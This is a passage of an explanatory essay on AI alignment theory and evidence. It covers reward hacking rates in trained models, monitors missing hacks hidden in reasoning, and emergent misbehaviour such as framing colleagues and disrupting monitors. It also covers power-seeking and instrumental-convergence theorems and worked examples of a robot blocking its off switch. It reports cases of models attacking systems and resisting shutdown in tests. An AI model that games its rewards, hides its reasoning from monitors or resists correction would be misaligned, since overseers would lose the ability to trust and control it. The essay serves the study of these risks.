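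The evidence from trained models therefore supports one part of the case about explicit planners. Real scoring systems contain gaps, strong optimisation finds them, and a model can understand what people want and exploit the gaps anyway. A planner with the same score would face the same gaps, and it could exploit a gap even if doing so had never been rewarded. The rates at which trained models hack are much weaker evidence about planners. o3 planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs with the same prompt, whereas a planner would hack whenever it predicted that hacking would score highest, and never otherwise. A habit of cheating on tests also doesn't show that a model maximises anything in general.

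### Whether more capable models hack more

Newer releases don't show hacking rising with ability, although the comparison of open models might suggest that it does. *Reward Hacking*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks with no honest solution.

| Tasks | Instruction about hacking | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
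|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | None | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding problems | Told not to | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | Told not to | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The improvement has not been steady. In security exercises, several Claude models attacked real computer systems after a configuration error left them connected to the internet. When Anthropic recreated elements of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true of the recreation. Recklessly pursuing a task differs from exploiting a faulty score, but the two are closely related.

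More capable models can find more hacks, and how often they use them seems to depend heavily on their training. Anthropic says that reducing hacking gets harder as models advance. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that hacks have become more varied and sophisticated. Some of the measured decline in hacking could therefore be due to hacks that the tests no longer catch.

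### From hacking to other misbehaviour

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack coding tasks during reinforcement learning also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. Anthropic's models and training tasks are private, so Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open ones at the UK AI Security Institute and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They trained four models on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In the other, the prompt didn't mention the loopholes, but the models had first been trained on about 70,000 invented documents describing them.

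All four models learned to hack under most training settings with the prompt, but only two did with the documents alone. The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The worst model in the documents version misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across six tests, and more than four fifths of that came from one test, in which it framed a colleague 65% of the time.

Golechha and colleagues also trained control models the same way, but with the loopholes closed. Most of the models that had hacked with the prompt misbehaved more than their controls on tests of framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor, but the largest model barely changed. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, that model misbehaved less than its control. The documents alone made two of the four models misbehave more before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not found.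 Learning to hack can evidently lead to other misbehavior, but these results don't show that it usually does, or to what extent.

### What happens when developers penalise hacks

The obvious response is to deduct points each time a monitor catches a hack during training. Suppose the penalty is 10 points and the robot can fool its sensor with grey tape or clear film, either of which earns 12 points before penalties. The monitor catches the tape 90% of the time and the film 10% of the time.

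| Behaviour | Average score after penalties |
|---|---|
| Grey tape | 12 − 0.9 × 10 = 3 |
| Clear film | 12 − 0.1 × 10 = 11 |
| Honest cleaning | 9.4 |

The penalty stops the use of grey tape, but using the film still earns more reward than cleaning, so further training strengthens the hack that the monitor misses. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) makes this argument about safety rules in general. If breaking a rule still increases reward after penalties, training can teach a model to treat the rule as an obstacle. Baum adds that a model able to recognise alignment training might learn to obey the rules only during that training. The argument is based on an analysis of incentives, without measurements.

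Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts affect what a model wrote in its reasoning, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). It estimated the effect from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate.

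If the signs in the solutions reflected the true number of hacks, silent hacks became about four times as common, while openly discussed ones fell by only a tenth. The vocabulary changed far more than the behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Remedies with measured effects

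Instructions reduce reward hacking most when they forbid a specific exploit. METR's general instructions hardly affected o3's hacking, but when Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit in each setting, invalid sales fell almost to zero, though hacking of the coding tests fell much less. Outside experiments, developers seldom know in advance which exploit to forbid. Letting models skip impossible items also helps. In a data-entry task with one missing assignment, this option cut the rate of invented answers to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model.

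Instructions given during training may affect how hacking spreads. In one proposed method, *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model that it may hack, hoping that it won't then associate hacking with disobedience. In the British replication, a prompt that asked the model to hack led to the most misbehaviour on average, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's results. Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that the low rates and wide margins of error make this result hard to interpret.

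Better tests remove the reward for a hack instead of punishing it. METR recommends using a monitor to find exploits and then repairing the scoring code, so that training doesn't also reward evading the monitor. The closest measurement of this approach comes from the control models in the British experiment. With the loopholes closed, they had nothing to exploit, and most of them misbehaved less elsewhere. Repairs work only for loopholes that somebody finds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a flawed grader that assigns the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated one.

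Detecting reward hacking depends heavily on what models write in their reasoning. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) report that, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%, language models judging other agents' work caught 62% of hacks when they could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when they could see only its actions. Their own small detector, at roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost, caught 83% with the reasoning but only 9% without it. A version trained on actions alone caught 23%. The agents had hacked because a prompt told them to, and spontaneous hacks may look different.

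A false-alarm rate of 5% is also high when hacks are rare. METR found hacks in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST. At that rate, a judge that catches 62% of hacks would flag about 43 real hacks and almost 500 honest runs out of 10,000. A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

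When a monitor flags an attempt as a hack, Hu and colleagues' method, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. In their experiments, this prevented hacks, including some that the monitor couldn't detect, and the model still learned the task. They have tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

### Goal misgeneralisation

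A model can also learn the wrong goal when its reward correctly describes what the designers want. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known example in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Both goals earned the same reward in every training situation.

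One way to tell reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation is to apply the training score to the bad behaviour. A robot that tapes over its sensor gets a high score of 12, so it is hacking. A robot trained in offices where all the dust lay under desks might, in a new building, keep sweeping under clean desks and ignore a filthy corridor. It would score close to 0, so it has misgeneralised its goal. A better score would fix the first robot, but the second needed training in more varied offices. An explicit planner with a handwritten utility function can't misgeneralise its goal in this way, though one with a utility function learned from examples can.

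The causes of reward hacking are harder to distinguish in language models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether reasoning training increased gaming because it had rewarded hacks or because models had overgeneralized from honest successes. For example, a model trained only on correct tests might learn to make tests pass, and would then cheat the first time it was given a faulty one.

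It is similarly hard to tell whether a trained model seeks reward, because a model that pursues its grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the intended goal as long as the grader rewards the right things. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers train a model on invented documents that make it believe the grader rewards something in conflict with the intended goal. If the model's behaviour then follows its new beliefs about the grader, it was seeking reward.

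## Why agents with different goals would seek the same means

If the same means helped with most goals, people could predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing which goal it had learned. A cleaning robot, a delivery robot and a security robot have different jobs, but each could get more done with a spare battery. Getting the battery is an *instrumental goal*, which an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals.

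In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that giving an AI system a harmless goal doesn't make it harmless. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One such drive is self-improvement.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so we can infer little about a system's goals from its intelligence. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals. Bostrom proposes survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Later writers often group these as forms of power.

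### Three claims in one thesis

Thorstad points out that warnings about power-seeking AI run together three claims, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals to reach them.
2. Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Even if power would help an agent achieve many of its goals, the agent may not seek it, because it may also care about things that seeking power would harm. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Gaining power may also require giving up something the agent values more. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow notes that being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't at all likely to try to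 become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way.

Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could get power with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so the reply already assumes something about the agent's desires. This answer is only partly right, because a more capable agent needs less time and fails less often, whatever it wants. But ability doesn't remove an objection to the means themselves, such as Thorstad's objection to robbery. In an explicit planner, that objection has to be a term in the utility function, and designers can leave it out as easily as they left out the vase.

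Sharadin (2024) raises a more basic objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He argues that Bostrom's case needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts, including the one based on raising probabilities, undermine the frightening conclusions. The lack of a suitable account matters less for an explicit planner, because its formula already defines promoting its goal as raising expected utility.

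### Counting goals at a fork

Suppose the cleaning robot must choose between two doors. Going through the left door shuts it down for good. The right door leads to a room where it can settle by the window, at the desk or next to the plant. We don't know the robot's goal, so we draw the utility of each of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to be the best one. Three of the four are in the room, so a robot that cares only about where it ends up takes the right door with probability 0.75.

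We can show the same result without probabilities by taking any utility function that makes shutdown the best state and swapping the value of shutdown with that of each state in the room in turn.

| Utility function | Shutdown | Window | Desk | Plant | Best door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Left |
| Shutdown and window swapped | 6 | 10 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| Shutdown and desk swapped | 3 | 6 | 10 | 1 | Right |
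| Shutdown and plant swapped | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 | Right |

There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four states. Six of them make shutdown best, and each of those six has three swapped versions that make the room best. No two swaps give the same result, so they account for the other 18 assignments, all of which make the right door the better choice.

The 3 in 4 figure applies to a robot that gives the distant future nearly full weight. A robot that cared only about its next step would compare shutdown with standing in the doorway of the room. If the doorway's utility came from the same distribution, this robot would choose each door half the time.

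### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of counting into a theorem. They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here *V\** is the largest discounted total reward the agent could collect from state *s* if its reward function were *R*. The formula subtracts the reward for *s* itself because the agent is already there and can't affect it. The fraction in front turns the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as *γ* approached 1, into an average per step.

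If each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average of a single draw. The doorway of the room has a power of 0.75, the average of the best of three draws.

These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the average included only a reward function that rewarded the robot solely for being shut down, shutdown would count as the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues therefore state their results for "most" reward functions. They consider every way of redistributing a reward function's rewards among the states, as in the table. A claim holds for most reward functions if, for every starting reward function, at least as many of these versions favour it as oppose it. Every version counts equally, however likely anyone is to build an agent with it.

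Suppose that the futures open to an agent after action A include a relabelled copy of the futures open after action B, and that the agent can reach each set only by taking the corresponding action. Then A is optimal for most reward functions, at every discount rate. The proof again swaps the rewards of matching states. This turns each reward function that favours B into one that favours A, and never turns two of them into the same one.

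Exact copies are rare in realistic environments. A further theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Only the final states they can reach matter to these agents, so the paths need not match. They tend to end up in larger sets of final states rather than in a set containing only a shutdown state. In the video game Pac-Man, this means most reward functions make it optimal to avoid a nearby ghost, even though few of those functions resemble the game's score.

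Keeping options open can be desirable. Turner and colleagues mention that optimal agents will tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it leaves them fewer possibilities. It is also not true by definition that optimal agents seek power. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state with a power of 0.75 and going northeast leads to one with a power of 0.67. Going northeast is still better with probability two thirds, because going through the more powerful state is usually a detour.

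### Splitting the shutdown state

One of Thorstad's objections replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, which an agent can never leave but where it can move freely among many harmless internal states, such as counting sheep. If the robot at the fork has nine dream states behind the left door instead of one shutdown state, the best of the twelve end states is behind that door 9 times in 12. The theorem used to predict that the robot would avoid shutdown now implies that it will enter Dreamland.

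Thorstad argues that this creates a dilemma. If most agents would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would see that all the dream states are much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

The best reply is that similar states shouldn't count separately. If the robot's utility depends only on the condition of the office, all nine dream states have the same utility and count as a single draw, so the best state is in the room 3 times in 4 again. But this depends on an assumption about the goal, which can also reduce the number of draws for the room. If only dust matters, and the floor is equally dusty wherever the robot settles, the three places in the room also count as one draw.

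Two outcomes should therefore count as different only if the difference matters to a goal that an agent might plausibly have. The imbalance is still large for goals about the outside world. A robot that is switched on can change an office in thousands of ways, while one that is switched off can't change it at all. The objection does show that the theorem needs some assumptions about goals.

The prediction that most goals favor survival can reverse depending on what the goals are about. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example based on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player starts with five possible moves. Suppose that all of them are fatal except climbing down the ladder. If the agent's goals are about which button it presses, four goals in five lead to its death. If they are about which room it reaches later, most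 goals lead it down the ladder.

### Goals an agent could have had

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a given agent by permuting its goals, because an agent maximises its own utility function, not rearranged versions of it. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime gets the highest value in three quarters of the ways of rearranging these numbers. Yet he is no more likely to commit a crime than before, because his values come from his upbringing and his capacity to learn, not from shuffling numbers among actions.

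A defender of the theorem can reply that it was meant for people who don't know an agent's goal and would be rash to assume a convenient one. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some reward functions are more likely than others. But they add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

That worry is reasonable, and the earlier failures of proxies support it. But the support comes from evidence about what designers get wrong, and the count of permutations adds little to it. If designers mean a robot to value clean floors but give its battery charge slightly the wrong weight, the robot's goal is very close to the intended one and was not produced by shuffling utilities at random. To predict what the robot will do, we need to know whether power helps with goals of that kind.

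### Training does not draw goals at random

The original theorem covers only optimal agents in finite, fully observable environments. Turner and Tadepalli dropped the optimality requirement by considering any procedure that takes in some setting, such as the reward function used in training, and produces a choice. The procedure is *retargetable* from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one if every setting that leads to the smaller set can be rearranged into *n* settings that lead to the larger set, with no two rearrangements coinciding. At least *n* times as many settings then lead to the larger set as to the smaller one.

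In the Pac-Man example, a perfect maximiser is retargetable, and so are much cruder procedures. One such procedure reads a number from 1 to 6 and runs into the ghost only if the number is 1. Five of the six settings therefore keep Pac-Man alive, even though the procedure doesn't weigh consequences. A program that always runs into the ghost isn't retargetable, because no setting changes what it does.

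Turner and Tadepalli then argue that better training methods are more retargetable. DQN, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2015, can't explore well enough to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, whatever rewards designers attach to the items in the game. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms could reach a sword in one of them, as well as the key in the first room. It would train an agent to stay in the first room if the key earned more reward than the sword, and to leave if the two rewards were swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that, in the same way, sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that seek power in the real world for most settings of the reward.

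This improves on the original theorem, because real agents are never optimal, but it doesn't answer the objection about random goals. It now counts the settings that developers could choose, and developers choose very few of them, for particular reasons. A method that could train either a careful robot or a reckless one is retargetable whichever one its users train. Gallow similarly concedes, before setting the matter aside, that training an agent for a task may well make it more likely to want that task than any of the countless alternatives.

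Convergence could also be stronger among goals that people choose for agents than among random goals. Companies want agents that run projects, write software and make money. Extra computing power, access and funds would help with most of those jobs, but much less with an arbitrary preference about where a robot should stand. How far an agent goes in gathering these resources would depend on what else it had learned to care about.

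A direct test on trained models would give a model many different goals, offer it the same opportunity to gain resources or access each time, and count how often it took the opportunity. Measurements of reward hacking and Anthropic's recreation of its security incident have different designs. In the recreation, Claude Mythos 5 acted harmfully far more often than two newer models. This shows that models differ greatly in how far they will go for a task, which is hard to explain by the usefulness of the means alone. But because all three models faced the same situation, the result can't show that different goals lead to the same means.

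### A bias and not a guarantee

In his main argument, Gallow grants that an agent's desires are random. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to satisfy the agent, that its desires are as likely to be stronger than average as weaker, and that its desire for one outcome is independent of its desires for the others. In a single choice between two options, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one, even if one would bring it great wealth.

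With three or more options, some are more likely than others to be the best choice, depending partly on how much they leave to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average over several outcomes, so it is seldom very high or very low. Suppose one option has a certain result and two others are gambles spread over a huge number of outcomes. Both gambles will have an expected utility close to the average. The certain option is above average half the time, so it is the best choice with a probability of about one half, leaving about a quarter for each gamble. This is about as low as a probability can be with three options, since Gallow proves that none can fall below 25%. With *n* options, the minimum is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

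He finds two more biases when an agent makes several choices in a row. In many simple cases, it is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them. It is also more likely to pick options that allow more choices later. Suppose five prizes appear on successive days, and the agent can take only one and cares only about which one it gets. It will let the first prize go with probability 4 in 5, because its favorite is equally likely to be any of the five.

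But a bias towards later choices can lead an agent to risk its life. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Far more plans begin with a round of roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires that commits itself to a plan in advance will probably play. Improving its own reasoning might make an agent's future harder to predict, and then the bias against leaving things to chance would count against self-improvement.

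Gallow also points out that one outcome can be more likely than another without being likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone says either. Even if random desires made an agent a little more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, it might still be very unlikely to do either.

How reassuring this is depends on the size of the bias. If one door leads to 999 end states and the other to only one, the agent is nearly certain to choose the first. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Both replies apply to a choice between two doors. An agent in the world has an enormous number of plans to pick from, and it isn't obvious that most of the plans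 with many later choices involve harming anyone. Gallow suggests that most of them might leave people unharmed, since other people tend to force more decisions on an agent.

### How strong convergence can be

Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence. An agent with a random utility function chooses between two positions, one more powerful than the other. Convergence is *weak* if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, *strict* if it is more likely to, and *absolute* if it is certain to. By "random" he means only that no outcome is favoured in advance, no utility function is ruled out, and the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

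One measure of power is the range of probabilities an agent can give to the possible outcomes. How strongly agents with different goals converge on the same means depends on how two such ranges compare.

| What the more powerful position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Everything the other position offers, and something more | Strict |
| Everything the other position offers, with room to improve on it in every direction | Absolute |
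| A relabelled copy of what the other position offers, and something more | Weak |
| A relabelled copy, with room to improve on it in every direction | Strict |

A general-purpose resource is the clearest example of absolute convergence. Suppose the robot can pick any one of three outcomes and give it a probability of 50%, with the others at 25% each. A better battery would change these probabilities to 60% and 20%. If the robot values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, its expected utility rises from 0.625 to 0.7. It would gain under any other utilities too, unless it valued all three outcomes equally. With the utilities above, it would try to get the battery even at some risk of ending in the worst outcome, as long as that risk was below about 11%.

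This is the best answer to Thorstad's complaint about permutations, because it doesn't depend on counting goals. Every agent with any preference among the outcomes has a reason to take the battery, whatever process gave it that preference. But real options are seldom so easy to compare. A bigger battery may be heavier, take longer to charge, or belong to someone else, and an agent can care about any of those things. Tarsney admits that he leaves out agents directly averse to seeking power, and that such aversions would rule out absolute convergence.

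When the ranges of options match only after the outcomes are relabelled, having more options may make no difference. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). An agent that prefers A to B goes up and one that prefers B to A goes down, so the two paths are equally likely.

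He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose, because different agents need different kinds of power. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position, "veto", lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another, "boost", lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

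| Agent | Expected utility of veto | Expected utility of boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The easy agent chooses the veto and the hard agent chooses the boost. Nobody can say which position offers more of the kind of power agents tend to seek without knowing which type of agent is more common, so instrumental convergence can't predict choices like this one.

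### Near-absolute power

Positions become easier to compare as one of them approaches *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent in that position can have its favourite outcome, whether it is easy or hard to please. No expected-utility maximiser would prefer any other position, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He therefore expects convergence to be a better guide to the behaviour of agents with a real chance of such power than to that of agents in a crowded world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't get close to it and trying has serious drawbacks.

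Even then, not every agent would make the attempt. If the best outcome is worth 1 and a failed attempt 0, an agent that expects 0.9 from leaving things as they are should try only if its chance of success is above 90%, while one that expects 0.1 should try at anything above 10%. Agents that are already satisfied are thus much less dangerous than agents that get little of what they want from the present world. This gives designers a reason to prefer goals that an agent can largely achieve without taking anything over.

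An agent can gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings anyone else proposes. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza, and the others' power doesn't reduce it. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't yield to each other.

Thorstad's third claim, about disempowering humanity, depends on that contest. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to reach one's goals, and Thorstad notes that an agent could seek it to save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense, but they add that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes it away from others. Their theorem compares the futures open to a single agent and doesn't model people who might want the same battery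 or try to switch the agent off.

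## Why a maximiser would resist shutdown or a change of goal

An explicit planner forecasts and scores its own shutdown like any other event. Suppose the cleaning robot has ten rooms left, each worth 9.4 units of dust, and predicts a 30% chance that its owner will switch it off before it starts. It could first wedge a bin over the off switch, but that would take as long as cleaning a room.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected utility |
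|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.7 × 94 | 65.8 |
| Block the switch | 9 × 9.4 | 84.6 |

The robot blocks the switch, and would do so at any chance of shutdown above 10%. It doesn't need a built-in goal of survival to do this. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Stuart Russell's summary, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

The same arithmetic applies to a change of goal. Suppose the owner is about to reprogram the robot to count broken vases against its score. The robot will then use the careful plan and remove only 8 units per room. By its present score, the ten rooms will be worth 80 instead of 94, so the robot would skip cleaning one room to prevent the change. The realistic agent that refuses to rewrite its own utility function has the same reason to stop other people from rewriting it.

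In general, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent scores possible futures by its present utility function.
2. Most futures in which someone has switched it off or given it another goal score lower, because less is then done for the present one.
3. The agent predicts that some plans would make these events less likely.
4. It therefore prefers those plans, provided that they cost less than they save.

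Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) add in *Corrigibility* that a maximiser would resist shutdown or a change of goal even if it knew that its programmers had meant to give it a different goal. Knowing this may give it a reason to behave as they want until it can resist correction.

If a goal takes time to reach, an early shutdown makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. This argument doesn't depend on how many possible goals favour survival, and Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, accepts Gallow's finding that agents with random desires have no bias towards survival. Clark also accepts that the argument gives an agent an incentive to resist shutdown but doesn't show that it will, because it may lose more by resisting than it gains.

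### Premises that can fail

An agent will resist shutdown or a change of goal only if it foresees the event, can affect it, and expects it to lower its score. A robot whose world model contains no off switch can't plan to block one. A robot without arms can do little to stop someone from unplugging it. If a robot's score counts dust removed by anyone, and an identical robot would take over at once, the first robot has no reason to resist shutdown.

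Most of the dispute concerns another premise, that the utility function doesn't reward compliance. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines a 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The theorem is that, under six conditions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. One condition is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

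An agent might prefer to stay on in general but prefer to stop once somebody has asked it to. Thorstad compares this with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. If worried people ask an agent to stop, it should also treat the request as evidence that carrying on will end badly.

Both replies work only if the agent's utility function gives weight to what people want. The cleaning robot's score has no term for disobeying its owner, so a request from her changes only the robot's forecast of what she will do next. Thorstad is right that an agent could have such a term, and that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to argue that the term will be missing or too weak.

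Even an agent that cares about people may resist shutdown. Clark considers an agent whose goal is the total welfare of a population. If ten people in a million control the off switch, and all million are equally well off, the agent could ruin the lives of those ten to avoid being switched off and lose only a hundred-thousandth of what it values. It would lose even less by deceiving them. Clark assumes that the agent sees no value in correction, but an agent that expected to make mistakes would have a reason to leave those people in control.

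Several leading language models have resisted shutdown in artificial tests, although clearer instructions reduced or removed the resistance in some of them.

### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. Such a system at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and makes sure people can correct any new agents it builds.

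Deducting points for blocking the off switch may not stop a robot from resisting shutdown. If the penalty covers blocking the switch with a bin, the robot may clean behind a locked door instead, or distract its owner. Soares and colleagues object that such an agent still has a reason to search for ways around the definition, and they want to build one that doesn't. They argue that designers shouldn't fix a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

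### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A maximiser would try to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong therefore looked for a way to make the AI indifferent to being destroyed.

Soares and colleagues studied the idea with a combined utility function that gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed payoff for shutting down if somebody does. They proved that the agent has a reason to prevent a press if the payoff is too low, and to cause one if it is too high. For example, the cleaning robot might be able to alarm its owner by ramming the furniture, which takes as long as cleaning a room and raises the chance of a press to 90%.

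| Payoff for shutdown | Leave the switch alone | Block the switch | Alarm the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.8 | 84.6 | 8.5 |
| 94 | 94 | 84.6 | 93.1 |
| 200 | 125.8 | 84.6 | 188.5 |

If the payoff is 94, the most the robot could get by working, it gains nothing by interfering in either direction. The designers can set the payoff slightly too high or too low without causing a problem, because interfering takes time. If it took no time, any payoff other than 94 would give the robot a reason to interfere.

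Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposes agents whose goal is to be shut down. If such an agent found a way to escape human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. It might manipulate people into shutting it down, perhaps by doing harm on purpose, but Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious.

Exact compensation removes the robot's reason to block the switch, but gives it no reason to keep the switch working. If the wire is loose and fixing it would lose the robot one unit of dust, the robot leaves it loose. If a helper is easier to build without an off switch, the robot builds it that way. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) points out that Soares and colleagues proved their own designs fail to make new agents obey shutdown commands. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an indifferent agent will follow shutdown instructions under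 certain conditions. One condition is that the agent will still be able to obey, no matter what it has done beforehand, and an indifferent agent has no reason to ensure this.

The timing of the compensation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a version that compensates the agent with the utility it would expect to receive from the moment it reaches the button. This agent can still prefer a route that avoids the button.

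Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that an indifferent agent also plans as if nobody will ever switch it off. Even if the owner nearly always switches the cleaning robot off at six, the robot might start taking the air vents apart at five to six, because the compensation makes up for any work left unfinished.

### A robot that is unsure of its goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted the robot to have a reason to keep its off switch working. In their off-switch game, the robot tries to maximise its owner's utility but isn't sure what that is. Suppose it is considering moving all the desks to clean behind them. It estimates a 0.6 probability that this is worth +10 to the owner and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let her decide whether to stop it.

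| Choice | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

The owner knows what she wants, so she stops the robot only if the plan is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a rational owner, and that it gains whenever it thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her.

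The robot's doubts affect its choice here because it can learn something about its owner's true utility from her decision. If lightning tripped the switch instead, the robot would learn nothing about her utility, and waiting could never be better than both acting and switching off.

The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain that the plan is good or the owner becomes less reliable. Let *p* be the probability that the plan is good and *e* the chance that the owner makes the wrong decision, whether the plan is good or bad. Acting at once is worth 10(2*p* − 1), and waiting is worth 10(*p* − *e*).

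| Probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait, owner never wrong | Wait, owner wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

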